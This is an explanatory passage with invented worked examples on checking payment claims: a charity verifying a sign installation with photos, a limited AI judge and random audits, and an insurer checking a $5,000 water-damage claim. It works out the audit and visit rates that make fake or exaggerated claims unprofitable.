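In this invented example, a parks charity pays $20 for screwing a new sign to a gate. The sign stays up for months, so an inspector can visit later, and the job doesn't depend on how long the worker stayed.

The worker uses the in-app camera to photograph the bare gate beside a card showing a fresh code. After fitting the sign, they receive a new code and have five minutes to take a close photo, a wider one, and a short clip in which they pull on each corner. If the phone has no signal, they can submit later, and a person reviews the claim.

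Ordinary software compares the pictures with earlier uploads and checks the codes and the location. The AI judge then answers questions that the charity published with the job: whether the wording is right, whether all four screws are in, whether the sign moves, and whether this is the same gate as in the first photo. It gives a verdict only after answering them. It can accept a claim when it is confident and nothing conflicts, but it can't reject one. It passes all other claims to a reviewer, who can ask for one retake.

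The charity holds each worker's last four payments for up to two weeks and randomly audits accepted claims before releasing the money. Assume that a fake costs the worker $1 to make, that one in ten passes, and that an audit always detects it. The audit probability that makes faking unprofitable then depends on how much pay is on hold:

| Earlier pay on hold | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|
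| None | 50% |
| $20 | 25% |
| $40 | 17% |
| $60 | 12.5% |
| $80 | 10% |

A new worker has about one audit in the first four jobs. If a visit costs $10, audits then cost about $1 per job. If reviewers handle 30% of claims at $1 each, the total is about $1.30, or 6.5% of the payment, plus a few cents for the AI judge. The charity could spend less by asking park staff to check signs they pass anyway.

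The design depends heavily on fakes being somewhat expensive. If a new tool cut the cost of a fake from $1 to 10 cents, the audit probability would rise to 19% for an established worker and 95% for a newcomer. The charity might then do better to send its own staff to every new worker's first gate.

### An illustration for a $5,000 claim

Suppose a household claims $5,000 from its insurer for water damage in a kitchen. An hour of an adjuster's time at $50 is 1% of the claim, so there is little reason to let an AI judge decide it. The judge can still save the adjuster time by comparing names, dates and account numbers across the documents, searching for earlier copies of the photos, and listing questions to ask.

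The household sends the original image files and photos from several angles, with a tape measure in view for scale. A valid provenance record supports the claim, but a missing one doesn't count against it. The adjuster then chooses what to see on a live video call, such as the inside of a cupboard or the floor under the sink. A household that can't make a video call gets a visit instead. The adjuster also confirms the plumber's invoice by calling a number the insurer found independently.

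Suppose this supports $3,500 of the claim and leaves doubts about the other $1,500. The insurer pays the $3,500 immediately, as Debevoise reports insurers often do when proof of fraud isn't definitive, and sends an inspector to check the rest. If a visit costs $150 and always reveals the truth, it pays for itself when the chance that the $1,500 is false exceeds 10%. Only a person can refuse payment, and they must give written reasons. A different person hears any appeal.

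Some exaggerated claims won't look suspicious, so the insurer also needs to visit some customers at random. Many policies allow it to refuse the whole claim if the customer lied deliberately. A customer who adds a false $1,500 to genuine damage of $3,500 would then risk losing the full $5,000, and a 30% chance of a visit would be enough to make the lie unprofitable. At $150 a visit, these checks would cost an average of $45 per claim, less than 1% of the $5,000 claimed.

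For this to work, the insurer has to choose claims for random visits before it pays anything. If it has already paid the $3,500 and can't recover it, a customer caught lying loses only the $1,500 they falsely claimed, so lying leaves them no worse off than telling the truth, even if the insurer visits every home. Honest customers chosen for a visit wait longer for their money, so the insurer should make those visits within a few days.
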